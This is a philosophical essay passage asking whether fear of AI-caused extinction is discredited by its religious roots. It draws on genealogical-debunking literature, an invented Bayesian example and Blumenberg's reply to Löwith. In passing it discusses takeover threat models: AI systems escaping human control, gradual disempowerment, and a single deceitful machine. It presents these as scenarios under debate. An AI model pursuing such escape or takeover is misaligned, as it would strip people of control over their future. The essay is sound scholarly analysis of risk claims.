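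Lewis objects to explaining why someone holds a belief before showing that the belief is false. If a man says he has a large bank balance, we can find out whether this is wishful thinking by going through his accounts. His psychology becomes relevant only if the sums are wrong and we want to know why he got them wrong. Likewise, a religious inheritance might explain very well why intelligent people came to believe a bad argument about AI, once someone has shown that the argument is bad.

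People who fear AI can be Bulverists too, for example if they explain Andreessen's optimism by his investments in technology companies and leave his point about goals unanswered. The philosopher John Searle avoided this kind of reply when he defended the view that a real world exists independently of our minds. As Ward recounts, Searle held that exposing the psychological origins of his opponents' view would not refute it, so he dealt with their arguments.

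Cegłowski's example of the visitors in robes is a problem for Lewis's advice to check the argument itself, because an ordinary person may miss the error in a clever believer's reasoning.

### Arguments that a reader can and cannot check

The reply about the genetic fallacy works best when the reader can see the whole argument. Boudry's example is the theorem that there is no largest prime number. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so the result must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. Someone who has followed this proof can forget where it came from, and Boudry remarks that it would make no difference if one's maths teacher had been a Nazi.

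Few beliefs are like that. Ross (2021), in *Forms of the Genetic Fallacy*, distinguishes a reason for believing something from a reason why it is true, and gives the example of a person who believes there are billions of galaxies because the astronomer Carl Sagan said so. Sagan's word is a good reason to believe in the galaxies, but it is not the reason they exist. Learning that he had guessed would undercut the belief.

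Many people who worry about AI rely on someone else's judgement. A reader who thinks extinction is a real possibility because Hubinger puts it above 10% has reason to care if his estimate came from a religious upbringing and not from knowledge of AI. Pointing out the genetic fallacy doesn't help this reader, whose belief rests partly on where the estimate came from. But a religious upbringing would count against the belief only if it would have produced much the same estimate whether or not AI was dangerous.

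The same reader might be able to check some steps of the argument independently, though not all of them are as easy to check as a proof about primes. The policy that *The Argument*'s reviewer shares with Lewis is a good one for the parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that the reviewer could assess.

Even people who accept all this can find it useful to ask where a belief came from. Ward argues that critiques of a belief's origins have a proper place in inquiry even when they are fallacious as refutations. Someone who knew that Buckland hoped to reconcile geology with Genesis would have had good reason to look for mistakes in his account of the gravel, which he thought a single flood had left. A critic who suspects that religion has made people too confident about AI could likewise look hardest at the premises where the evidence is thin.

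The reply also gives no reason to believe the AI argument. In 1823 Buckland's supporters could have correctly said that the biblical ancestry of his theory did not make it false, but it was false anyway.

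## When the causes of a belief are evidence about its truth

A geologist in 1823 could look at the gravel. Most people who hear warnings about AI can't check the evidence themselves, so they consider who is worried. If people who build AI systems for a living think the systems might kill everyone, perhaps they know something that others don't. This is a sensible way to reason, and it makes the causes of those people's beliefs relevant.

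### Arguing from the fact that people believe something

Klement uses "genetic reasoning" for any attempt to support or discredit a belief by looking at how it came about, and he thinks people often do the supporting kind well. He imagines being asked where the 2004 Olympics will be. He is confident that the answer is Athens but can't remember how he learned it, so his only evidence is that he has the belief. He knows, though, that he rarely forms such beliefs by guessing. The best explanation of his confidence is that he read it in a newspaper or got it from some other reliable source, so Athens is probably right.

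People also argue this way from the beliefs of whole communities. Klement gives a rough argument for historical Christianity: generations of people have believed that the scriptures describe a real man, and the best explanation is that he existed and others passed on what he did. Klement doesn't endorse this argument, but is interested in the reply that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains the belief better. That reply is a proper answer, though it looks like a textbook genetic fallacy, because the argument itself relies on a claim about what caused the belief.

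Appeals to expert concern about AI have the same form:

> Many well-informed people believe that AI could cause human extinction.
> The best explanation is that they have learned something about AI that makes it dangerous.
> So AI is probably dangerous.

A critic who replies that these people absorbed an apocalyptic tradition is disputing the second line, which is fair when the argument relies on an estimate like Hubinger's.

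The critic still needs evidence that the tradition explains the concern better than knowledge of AI does. The reply also does not weaken the case of someone who argues from the four premises without mentioning who else accepts them.

An inference of this kind can be good until we learn more. Klement describes seeing a man in a business suit walk into a convenience store and inferring that he will buy something. If the man is also wearing a ski mask and waving a pistol, the inference no longer holds. Someone who trusted AI researchers and then learned that most of them had grown up expecting the end of the world would have to reconsider in much the same way.

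### What learning the cause can do

In conversation, people usually make the charge more bluntly, saying that you only believe something because of how your parents raised you. The philosopher Roger White examined this charge in his 2010 paper "You Just Believe That Because…" and concluded that it is weaker than people tend to feel. Learning what caused a belief may prompt someone to reassess it, show that it never had good support, or make no difference.

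Remembering that her fear of the white mushrooms came from her grandmother might lead Anna to check the field guide, or to realize that the witch was her only reason for it. It might also change nothing, if she looked the mushrooms up years ago.

When the fact that people believe something is part of the evidence for it, learning why they believe it can remove that part of the evidence. Suppose ten people in Ben's building tell him that the neighbours are having a party on Saturday, and he thinks ten people are unlikely to be wrong. Then he finds out that all ten heard it from a joker on the ground floor, who announces a party every week whether or not there is one. This explanation of their belief is truth-independent, meaning that it would hold equally well whether the belief was true or false. Ben should now give no weight to the ten people's agreement. But he hasn't learned that there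 is no party, and if he has also seen the neighbours carrying crates of drink upstairs, he should still expect one.

This is undercutting, and it can happen to a true belief. Korman and Locke, in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, describe Fred, who believes Fermat's Last Theorem because he remembers a mathematician friend telling him it had been proven. He then learns that he really heard it from a society of Fermat's descendants, who know nothing about mathematics and spread the story for profit. Fred should stop believing the theorem until he has a better source, even though it is true and Andrew Wiles completed a proof of it in 1994.

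White's own conclusion is stronger. According to Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, White holds that learning that a belief's causes had nothing to do with its truth can never, by itself, weaken one's justification for it. Silva disagrees, citing the example of Reggie, who believes in God because of testimony and some philosophical arguments. Reggie notices that the people who find these reasons convincing mostly grew up in religious communities, as he did. Silva thinks it would be reasonable for Reggie to become slightly less confident, and that this makes sense only if he has lost some justification.

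Silva seems right about Reggie if part of Reggie's confidence comes from the thought that the arguments strike him as good, since his upbringing would explain why they do even if they were bad. White's view fits better when a person can check each step of an argument, as with the proof that there is no largest prime.

### When an upbringing is a reason for doubt

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) opens with a worry that troubled the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Philosophers often distinguish statements that are true because of what their words mean from statements whose truth also depends on how the world is. Cohen later realized that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept this distinction and Harvard students tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. He suspected that he accepted it because he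 had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

Influences like this affect most of what people believe about God, morality and politics. If they always made a belief irrational, people would have to give up a great many beliefs, which Vavova thinks is absurd. She proposes instead that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it.

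She illustrates this with an imaginary experiment. You watch a video, read some data on whether pets help chronically ill patients, and become convinced that they do. The experimenters then tell you that hidden cues in the video pushed half the participants towards a particular reading of the data, but they won't say which half you were in. You can't reason that because pets do help, and you believe they do, you must have been in the half that wasn't influenced. You have learned that there is a 50% chance that something distorted your judgement, and you can't use the belief in question to work out whether it did.

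The experimenter might also be under some hidden influence, as anybody might, but she has no particular reason to think so and can carry on as before.

Cohen's case is harder. He regarded the two universities as equally good places to learn philosophy, and his years at Oxford didn't change his mind about that. One group of students must be wrong about the distinction, and he has no independent reason to think it is the Harvard group, so Vavova says he should become less confident in his own view. He could have stayed confident if he had known, say, that Harvard's professors were so charismatic that students followed them blindly, while Oxford's were dull.

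The same test applies to a researcher who grew up in a church that expected the end of the world and now thinks AI may kill everyone. Her upbringing alone is not enough reason to doubt her view. She would have a reason if researchers from such homes gave much higher estimates of the risk than equally knowledgeable colleagues from secular homes. But unless there was some reason to think that a secular home better prepares people to judge AI, the colleagues would have the same reason to doubt their own estimates, since they might have grown up too complacent about disaster. A critic who asks only the researchers from religious homes to lower their estimates assumes that a secular upbringing is neutral.

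The critic also can't start from the claim that AI is not dangerous and conclude that the church must have misled her, because that assumes the answer. She would make the same mistake if she said that AI is dangerous and her church had luckily prepared her to see it.

White worried that any demand for independent support would lead to scepticism about everything, since nobody can show on independent grounds that they aren't a brain in a vat. Vavova avoids this by requiring people to revise a belief only when they have a positive reason to think they are wrong, so the researcher doesn't need to prove that religion never affected her thinking.

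White also argued that worries about upbringing are really worries about disagreement. On this view, Cohen is bothered because intelligent people at Harvard disagree with him. Vavova answers that if a dictator brainwashed a whole population into the same belief, nobody would disagree, but anyone who learned of the brainwashing would still have reason to doubt the belief. So even if everyone in a culture feared AI, their agreement wouldn't protect the fear from a challenge based on its origins.

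In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) gives another reason to worry less about what caused a belief. She argues that there is sometimes more than one rational response to the same evidence. If so, one researcher might rationally put the chance of extinction at 2% and another at 20%, and learning that upbringing explains the difference needn't show that either is irrational. Vavova replies that an influence can still push people away from their own standards, for example by making someone who values consistency accept beliefs that conflict. Schoenfield's view therefore gives the two researchers only limited reassurance, and it doesn't help a third person decide whether to plan for 2% or 20%.

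### Why someone looked and what they found

Some influences affect what people investigate but not what they conclude. In *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*, Schechter describes feeling a bit hungry, looking in his fridge and noticing that the bulb had burned out. His hunger helped cause his belief and had no connection with whether the bulb worked, but it gives him no reason to doubt what he saw.

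A childhood full of sermons about the last days might lead someone to study the dangers of AI. If she then runs experiments that other people can repeat, her childhood explains why she chose the subject but not the results she got. A religious ancestry that only draws people's attention to a danger doesn't discredit their conclusions about it, though people who share that ancestry might look harder for this danger than for others.

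Schechter thinks that debunking works by removing the explanations of how a belief could be right. Before Ben heard about the joker, he could suppose that the ten people had seen an invitation. Afterwards he has no good explanation of how they could be right except by luck. To debunk AI researchers' concern in this way, a critic would have to make it implausible that their knowledge of the systems contributed much to it.

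A prediction can be reasonable even though the event it predicts didn't cause it. A person who believes there is a cup on the table usually believes it because the cup is there, but nobody believes in a future extinction because it has happened. A critic might therefore say that the belief in extinction has no connection with the fact. But as Korman and Locke show, tomorrow's sunrise doesn't cause the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow either, and nobody should give up that belief for that reason.

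Korman and Locke discuss an alternative condition, that whatever explains the belief should also explain the predicted fact. If a doctor predicts a patient's death because she has seen his tumour, her prediction meets this condition, since the tumour may also kill him. The belief that AI will cause extinction would meet it if people held the belief because of features of AI systems that could also bring about the disaster. Korman and Locke find problems with this condition too, and prefer to ask whether the facts that explain a belief support it. On either condition, a critic who wants to debunk the fear of AI has to show that people got it from something other than the properties of AI.

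### How far to move: a worked example

Suppose the concern about AI comes partly from knowledge and partly from a tradition. The invented numbers below help show how strong the concern would then be as evidence.

Imagine 2,000 civilizations at our stage of technology. The AI extinction claim is true in 100 of them and false in the other 1,900, so before a person looks at who is worried, the chance that it is true in their civilization is 5%. This is the person's prior.

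Now suppose that widespread concern among informed people arises in 80% of the civilizations where the claim is true and 20% of those where it is false. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, is 0.80/0.20 = 4. Concern arises in 80 of the 100 civilizations where the claim is true and 380 of the 1,900 where it is false, so a person who sees concern around them should put the chance that the claim is true at 80/460, or about 17%.

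Next, add a religious tradition that produces concern 75% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. In the remaining 25% of cases, concern arises or fails to arise just as it did before. The probabilities of concern become:

P(concern if the claim is true) = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.95

P(concern if the claim is false) = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.80

The likelihood ratio is now 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. The tradition has added concern in 15 civilizations where the danger is real and 1,140 where it isn't. Concern now appears in 95 civilizations where the claim is true and 1,520 where it is false, so the chance that the claim is true, given concern, is 95/1,615, or about 6%.

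Finally, suppose there is separate evidence for the claim, such as a troubling experiment, that turns up in 60% of the civilizations where the claim is true and 20% of those where it is false. Its likelihood ratio is then 3.

| What the person knows | Claim true | Claim false | Chance that it is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet about who is worried | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Informed people are worried, and there is no tradition | 80 | 380 | 17% |
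| Informed people are worried, and the tradition is at work | 95 | 1,520 | 6% |
| The same, with separate evidence | 57 | 304 | 16% |

In general, the odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 4 to 19, which is 4 chances in 23, or about 17% again.

In this example, the debunking story removes nearly all the weight that expert concern had, but that only moves the person back towards 5%. If the tradition always produced concern, the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1 and the chance would be 5%, the same as if the person had never heard about the concern. A tradition that produces concern equally often in both kinds of civilization can't push the chance any lower, so this kind of debunking undercuts the claim without rebutting it.

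A person may be unsure whether the tradition has this power. If they think it equally likely that it works as described and that it has no effect, the experts' concern has a probability of 0.875 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false, and the probability of the claim given that concern is about 8%. So someone who only half believes the debunking explanation should still give up most of the 12 points that the experts' concern had added.

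The 5% estimate needs its own support. A critic could say that the person inherited it from the tradition too, but that is a separate objection about how people judge the premises. If the estimate comes from a fair assessment of the four premises, learning about the tradition gives the person no reason to change it.

The separate evidence also has to be independent. If the troubling experiment is what alarmed the experts, counting both the experiment and their alarm counts some of the evidence twice. The tradition also shouldn't have taught the person to overrate the separate evidence.

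In *Irrelevant Cultural Influences on Belief*, McKenna raises a problem of this sort about global warming. A 2017 Yale report found that 97% of liberal Democrats and 42% of conservative Republicans in the United States thought it was happening. McKenna reviews psychological research suggesting that people on both sides fit their beliefs about such topics to their politics. This led the left to the correct view of the climate, but it also made them too doubtful that nuclear waste can be buried safely. McKenna concludes that some people who correctly accept that humans are warming the planet are not justified in believing it.

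These people may have since found good reasons for their beliefs, but McKenna answers that politics also affects how people weigh new information, so reasons that seem independent may not be. Similarly, someone who already fears AI could weigh an alarming experiment differently because of that fear. But McKenna's argument is about how laypeople form their beliefs and gives no reason to doubt that the planet is warming. McKenna also cites work suggesting that experts don't reason this way about subjects within their own expertise. If that extends to AI researchers, their concern would be harder to debunk than the public's.

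### Could the cause make the claim less likely?

Debunking can't push a person below the prior unless the cause of a belief produces it more often when it is false than when it is true. Suppose the tradition somehow led to concern in 60% of the civilizations where the AI extinction claim is true and 90% of those where it is false. Concern would then be evidence against the claim and would lower its probability from 5% to about 3%.

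Klement calls such causes "anti-reliable" and thinks they are rare. A magic eight-ball is an unreliable way to settle yes-or-no questions, but it is right about half the time, so learning that a belief came from one is no reason to believe the opposite. His anti-reliable cases are odder, such as mirrors that make a cat under the mat look as if it is on top of it, or teenagers determined to disagree with their parents about everything.

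Klement's other example is an astrologer who makes very detailed predictions. They are nearly always false, but so are anyone's detailed guesses about a stranger's life. If she predicts that you will marry a dentist called Martin in June, that is extremely unlikely, but no less likely than it was before she predicted it. So a prediction isn't necessarily less likely to be true because its source is usually wrong. The *AI 2027* scenario of biological weapons, a chemical spray and drones is likewise improbable because it contains so many details, and it would be just as improbable if its writers had never heard of Revelation.

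Religion would count against the AI extinction claim in this way only if it made people more alarmed about AI when AI is harmless than when it is dangerous. It is hard to see how it could. An apocalyptic culture might be more alarmed by machines that look godlike, and those might be less dangerous than dull ones, but neither Thelot nor Cegłowski argues for any such effect. Their comparisons with prophecy would show at most that people in such a culture would be alarmed whether or not AI is dangerous. The long record of failed predictions is a different sort of evidence, since it may help to set the prior.

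### When people treat an explanation as debunking

Philosophers have argued about when an explanation should reduce confidence in a belief. Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, in *When and why people think beliefs are "debunked" by scientific explanations*, tested when people think it does. They ran five online experiments with paid American volunteers. In the first three, participants read about Michael, who believes one of six claims about science, religion or morality, such as that there is a God or that germs cause some diseases.

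In the first experiment, participants read that a brain scan showed activity in a certain region when Michael stated his belief. Some read that this activity usually accompanies true beliefs, some that it usually accompanies false ones, and some only that it accompanies beliefs on that subject. They then rated how Michael's confidence should change, from −3 (much more confident that the claim is false) to 3 (much more confident that it is true). The next three experiments used similar scales but varied whether the process behind the belief was working properly.

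| Experiment | Participants | What the explanation said | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 173 | The brain region goes with true beliefs | 1.36 |
| | | It goes with beliefs on that subject | 0.83 |
| | | It goes with false beliefs | −0.40 |
| 2 | 107 | The region is working normally | 0.75 |
| | | It is working abnormally | −0.06 |
| 3 | 258 | The belief goes with a normal process | 0.34 |
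| | | It goes with an abnormal process | −0.17 |
| 4 | 196 | The brain system is doing what it evolved to do | 0.39 |
| | | The brain system has a defect | −0.45 |

Participants responded sensibly when they knew how reliable the process was. They also didn't treat every scientific explanation as a threat, since they thought Michael should be more confident in a belief when the explanation merely identified a brain region behind it. The pattern also held in the third experiment, for explanations from genetics and cognitive and developmental psychology, though the two negative ratings in the second and third experiments were too close to zero to distinguish from no effect.

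The second experiment is the most revealing, because participants were told outright that activity in the region had no connection with whether the belief was true. That makes the likelihood ratio 1, so Michael's confidence should not change. Participants who read that the region was abnormal said roughly that, but those who read that it was normal mistakenly thought he should become more confident.

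The fourth experiment, which used only belief in God, tested whether "normal" meant common or healthy. The ratings depended on whether the system was working properly, but not on whether the brain activity was common or rare. Plunkett and colleagues conclude that people treat proper functioning as a sign that a process leads to the truth. They point out that this is a substantial assumption, since many philosophers and biologists reject the idea that evolution selects for true beliefs.

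Critics of AI warnings often choose words that suggest something has gone wrong, as Andreessen does with "cult". If people respond to cultural explanations as they did to the explanations in these experiments, the word probably makes listeners discount the warnings more than a neutral account of the same history would. But Plunkett and colleagues did not test cultural explanations, or Freud's idea that religion is wishful thinking. They also excluded many participants, including more than half of those in the fourth experiment, mostly for failing questions that checked their reading. The main results held when those participants' answers were included.

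In their last experiment, they asked 539 people how much they trusted an imaginary discovery about the brains of believers or atheists. Atheists were more sceptical when the discovery linked atheism to an abnormality than when it linked atheism to normal functioning. When the discovery was about belief in God, they were more sceptical if it linked that belief to normal functioning. Theists were more sceptical when the discovery linked belief in God to an abnormality, but that difference could have been due to chance. Similarly, people who fear AI might demand more evidence that their fear comes from apocalyptic religion than people who find the fear silly, who might accept that account too easily.

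## The view that religious inheritance distorts the details and not the danger

Religion could have shaped how people picture the danger from AI without much affecting whether the danger is real. Suppose Anna's grandmother was right that the white mushrooms are deadly but wrong that a charm protects against them. Anna should then keep avoiding the mushrooms and distrust the charm.

Moynihan, a writer and visiting researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, takes roughly this view of AI. In an essay in the magazine *Noema*, he finds old theological ideas on both sides of the argument about superintelligence and treats them as a reason to check how people frame the risk.

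### The echoes Moynihan finds

Some discussions of superintelligence remind Moynihan of medieval debates about God's power. Scholastic philosophers taught that everything in the universe has a reason for being as it is. Some Muslim and Christian theologians, including the Franciscan William of Ockham, objected that this view limited God, who could have made things otherwise. They distinguished what God has chosen to do, his "ordered" power, from the far wider range of what he could do, his "absolute" power. Moynihan likens this distinction to the one between aligned and unaligned AI, and a God whose power has nothing to do with virtue or vice to Bostrom's paperclip maker.

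AI extinction fears also echo the religious idea that mind will eventually perfect itself and that humanity may not survive this. The Greek words for "perfect", "end" and "die" are closely related, and Christian writers long disagreed about how eagerly to seek perfection. In the fourth century Gregory of Nyssa warned against reaching the limit of perfection too quickly, while the medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit tried to become divine by throwing off morality. Moynihan sees the same split today between people who want to slow AI down and "accelerationists", who want it to develop as fast as possible. The Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin came closer still to the modern version, because he thought technology was building a planetary brain whose arrival would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind".

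Moynihan also notices that some people who worry about AI expect a well-behaved superintelligence to answer every question and end disagreement, much as Christians have looked forward to a thousand years of happiness on Earth.

Most of this evidence shows resemblance rather than descent. Teilhard's theory certainly descends from Christianity, since he was open about it, but Moynihan doesn't trace a line of readers from Ockham to Bostrom. He relies on the general claim that monotheism did more than anything else to shape European thought, so that even atheists have inherited habits from it. He also points out that words for spiritual perfection in Sanskrit and Pali suggest extinction too, so the link between the two ideas is not only Abrahamic. Still, his advice needs less evidence than a debunking argument does, because checking a picture of the future that might be inherited takes little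 effort, while ignoring a real danger could do great harm.

### Löwith's case against progress

Moynihan draws on a dispute among German philosophers after the Second World War about another secular idea, progress. In a short 1949 paper, *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*, Löwith argued that belief in progress depends on Christian eschatology.

Löwith begins by arguing that the ancient Greeks and Romans thought history repeated itself, like the movements of the stars, rather than leading anywhere. When the Roman general Scipio destroyed Carthage, he remarked that Rome would one day meet the same fate. The historian Polybius admired him for it and drew the lesson that people should be moderate in success. Jews and Christians, by contrast, saw history as the story of salvation, with its goal in the future, and so they read the past as a promise of what was to come.

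In 1681 the French bishop Bossuet published a history of the world as directed by God's providence. Voltaire's own history, published in 1756, was largely a refutation of it and replaced God with human will and reason. But Voltaire still expected history to be heading towards a fulfilment. Löwith concluded that people who look forward to a better world are in this respect "still Jews and Christians".

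Löwith's complaint was mainly that modern people had combined two traditions inconsistently. They had given up the God who was supposed to guarantee a good ending but still expected one. Many readers instead took him to mean that progress is illegitimate because it is eschatology in disguise. His own argument is better because it identifies something missing: without God's guarantee, believers in progress need another reason to think that history will turn out well.

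### Blumenberg's reply

In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, first published in German in 1966, Blumenberg (1983) objected to the habit of calling modern things religious things in disguise, such as describing the modern work ethic as secularized monasticism or world revolution as the secularized end of the world. "Secularization" is also a legal term for the seizure of church property by worldly rulers, and Blumenberg thought that people who apply it to ideas should meet a similar standard of proof. They should identify the property, show that it originally belonged to Christianity, and show that someone else took it.

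He thought Löwith's claim failed this test because progress and the Last Judgement are too different to be the same property. God brings about the Last Judgement from outside history, whereas progress comes from what people are already doing, such as astronomers improving on earlier measurements. The two ideas also encourage different attitudes. For most of the Christian era people dreaded the end more than they hoped for it, and someone who expects God to end the world soon has little reason to begin a project that will take centuries.

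Blumenberg also gave a rival account of where the idea of progress came from. In the seventeenth century, scientists who shared a method found that they could go beyond Aristotle, whose authority had once seemed final. Meanwhile, writers quarrelled over whether modern literature could equal that of the ancients. Both experiences suggested that people could improve on the past, and later thinkers extended the idea to technology and society.

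Hegel, Marx and others went much further and described progress as the inevitable course of all history. Blumenberg explains this by what he calls "reoccupation". Christianity had taught Europeans to ask what history as a whole means, which the Greeks had not asked. Thinkers who abandoned the Christian answer still felt obliged to have one, so they used progress. The idea had worked well for astronomy, but it could not explain the whole of history.

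Suppose a village loses its priest and people start asking the doctor what happens after death. If he feels he has to answer, he will probably answer badly. The villagers should stop asking him about the afterlife, but they would be wrong to conclude that medicine is religion in disguise.

Löwith answered in a 1968 review that the Greeks' lack of a philosophy of history could hardly be an accident. Blumenberg could accept this, since he thought Christianity supplied the question, but he then needs some way to tell an inherited question from one that anybody might ask. His translator, Robert Wallace, considers the related objection that a question's origin has nothing to do with whether it deserves our attention, which is the genetic-fallacy reply applied to questions instead of claims. According to Wallace, Blumenberg thinks that when people have failed to answer a question for centuries,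 it helps to find out why anyone first asked it, but he doesn't want to ban any questions. Philosophers are still working on the dispute, and Gordon (2019), in *Secularization, Genealogy, and the Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, asks how to build on Blumenberg's work without repeating his errors.

Anyone who says that the fear of AI is "really" religious has to meet Blumenberg's standard too. Thelot's six stages show at most that the AI story has taken over prophecy's role of explaining how history ends. An idea can fill that role and still have come from somewhere else, so a critic would also have to show that the content came from scripture. But the first three premises describe a danger that would come from things people are already doing, so in this respect it is more like progress than like the Last Judgement.

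Blumenberg's account gives critics one good argument. If someone begins by saying that a machine might escape human control and ends by saying that it will settle the fate of the universe for all time, the second claim may owe more to an inherited question than to computer science.

### Optimism has the same ancestry

If Löwith is right, confidence that technology will turn out well has the same ancestry as fear that it will end in disaster, because eschatology contains both the disaster and the new world that follows. The philosopher Émile Torres, in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), calls the quarrel between people who expect doom and accelerationists a dispute among "family members who share most everything else". The Immanent Frame connects the manifestos of AI's salesmen to stories that men like the Victorian scientist Francis Galton told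 about science replacing Christianity as the force behind civilization's progress.

Some optimists even use biblical phrases. Compact's *AI and the Myth of the Machine* reports a talk in which Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said that people had to get through the "eye of the needle" without killing everybody to reach the "promised land of AI".

A critic who discounts the warnings because of their ancestry should therefore discount the promises of paradise too. Suppose someone gives extinction a 10% chance, paradise 40% and a more ordinary future 50%. Halving the first two raises the chance of the more ordinary future to 75%. So if this kind of discounting works at all, it favours people who expect AI to be an ordinary technology. But their view has an old ancestry as well. In Löwith's account, the Greek historians were convinced that future events would be of the same kind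 as past ones. That would have been a very bad forecast in 1750, on the eve of the Industrial Revolution.

Blumenberg's version counts less against optimists whose claims are modest. Expecting AI safety to improve because engineers have learned from particular failures doesn't require any religious idea. But anyone who is sure that technology always turns out well in the end is relying on a guarantee, and should be able to say who or what provides it.

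### Apocalypse and extinction

In *X-Risk* (2020), a history of the idea of human extinction, Moynihan argues that the idea is modern and that Enlightenment science made it possible. He distinguishes extinction, which ends the moral order, from religious apocalypse, which completes it by showing people that their suffering had a purpose.

The two ideas call for different behaviour. A believer who hears that the Last Judgement is near should repent, and trying to prevent it would be absurd. But people who hear that AI might kill everyone have every reason to try to prevent that.

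Scripture lacks the main content of the extinction fear, a world with nobody left and nothing put right, which makes it harder to argue that the fear came from there. The contrast is weaker for the other half of the AI extinction claim, a permanent loss of human control. A future in which people survive under a power they can't remove is closer to the reign of the Antichrist, although in Revelation that reign ends.

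People can also bring ancient expectations to modern ideas. Moynihan's example is Bertrand Russell, an atheist who wrote with self-pity about the eventual death of the universe. Moynihan thinks people can feel cheated of eternity only if part of them still expected it. He suspects that he made a similar mistake himself at the end of *X-Risk*, where he considered an ultimate triumph of intellect over nature.

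### Four features to doubt first

On this view, readers should be most suspicious of the parts of the AI story that religion would have led people to expect anyway. The obvious ones are a single sudden event, paradise and ruin as the only possible outcomes, one godlike agent, and a final solution to human problems.

None of the four premises mentions speed. AI systems could take over one job after another in companies and governments until people had no practical way of taking the jobs back, a process that Jan Kulveit and colleagues called "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms in such scenarios, but pointing out that the Last Judgement is sudden doesn't refute them. Some versions of the argument do depend on speed. According to El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book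 rest on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Speed also affects premise 3, because people who have years to notice a mistake are more likely to correct it.

The premises don't imply that avoiding extinction leads to paradise, and they allow for bad outcomes short of extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats human extinction, the collapse of civilization and permanent disempowerment as separate possibilities, and argues that extinction requires its own analysis. A reader who considers only paradise and ruin may skip that analysis, assume that losing control means death, and so overestimate the probability of premise 4. In the earlier invented example, lowering premise 4 from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 4%, though some of those 6 percentage points would go to futures in which people survive without control.

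The argument doesn't require a single godlike agent either, since its premises refer to systems in the plural. The theological echo is a useful warning here, because it is easy to move from "more intelligent than people" to "able to do anything". An all-powerful being would make premise 3 true by definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists more specific conditions, including access, persistence and weak safeguards, and has a chapter on why intelligence alone is not enough. An extremely clever system without access to laboratories, money or willing helpers might not be able to do much. Having many systems instead of one doesn't necessarily make people safer, though, because they might find it harder to switch off thousands of useful systems than one frightening one.

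The idea of a final solution appears only in the hopes, and it is the feature Moynihan most wants people to give up. He thinks human values keep changing as people argue and correct themselves, so it would be a mistake to fix an AI system permanently to what we value now. He wants people to aim for a world that is "survivable rather than solved". Premise 2 can still hold if human values change, because it needs only some stable human goals for AI systems to conflict with, and the wish not to be killed has been fairly stable.

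### A real risk in a familiar story

In 2022 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to a post that compared AI warnings to messianic religion, suggested that people might be misinterpreting a real risk to fit it into a Christian story. The commenter advised being cautious about imagining AI as a person and trying to see it as a more abstract economic and technological trend. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had described less centralized futures of this sort, focusing more on how fast the economy grows than on one machine that turns on its makers. The commenter thought such accounts might be underrated because they are complicated and unfamiliar.

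This view concerns which versions of the danger people repeat. A story about one deceitful machine is easier to remember and retell than one about economic doubling times, so its popularity is little evidence that it is more likely. Stories that aren't religious can have the same effect, and the commenter complained that people also misread worries about AI as part of a political fight over capitalism. But the commenter thought all this justified only a tiny change of mind compared with studying the details of AI itself.

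### Whether the framing affects the estimate

Moynihan's view is attractive partly because it seems to let people correct their picture of the danger without changing their estimate of its probability. Sometimes they can do this. If Anna discovers that the mushrooms do not kill at the full moon, she has no reason to think them less deadly, unless she had believed that the moon made them deadly.

This view is harder to defend when someone's estimate adds up the chances of several routes to disaster. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10%, with 7 points for a sudden takeover by one system and 3 for a gradual loss of control that ends in extinction. If the religious pattern has made the sudden takeover seem twice as likely as it should, correcting this reduces the 7 points to 3.5 and the total to 6.5%.

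But the same pattern might have led her to neglect the gradual route. If she looks at that route properly and raises her estimate for it from 3 points to 6, the total becomes 9.5%, almost where she started. In that case the inheritance would have distorted the details and not the danger. She would also have to change her plans, because guarding one powerful machine is a different task from keeping people in charge of many ordinary ones. She could not have learned beforehand from the history of theology that the two corrections would nearly balance.

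People's expectations of AI can affect how dangerous it becomes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses "AI successionists", who are open to digital minds replacing humanity, and a short-lived attempt in 2015 to found a religion around an AI "Godhead". It warns that such an ideology could persuade people to let machines set their goals for them. A belief in perfected intelligence would then help make premise 3 true.

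The hope of paradise could have a similar effect on people who don't want to be replaced. Suppose another year of testing would lower the chance that a new system kills everyone by half a percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 40 million lives on average. A company that expects the system to provide slightly better software would wait, but one that expects it to abolish death might reason that waiting a year would let roughly 60 million people die, and release it at once. If the company was wrong about abolishing death, its false hope would have made extinction more likely, even if it had estimated the danger correctly.

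## Whether concern about AI extinction depends on Abrahamic culture

To debunk the fear of AI extinction, a critic has to show that people would not have it without the religious tradition. If the fear does depend on that tradition, AI specialists who grew up in China or India should worry less than equally well-informed specialists who grew up in the United States. People who learned as children to expect the end of the world should worry more than people who didn't, and the arguments should persuade few readers without that upbringing.

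The ideal test would compare what AI researchers think about extinction with what their parents and teachers taught them about the end of the world. Nobody seems to have collected that data. Surveys of researchers by region, opinion polls by country, and a careful study of end-time beliefs in the United States each cover only part of the question.

### AI researchers who studied in Asia

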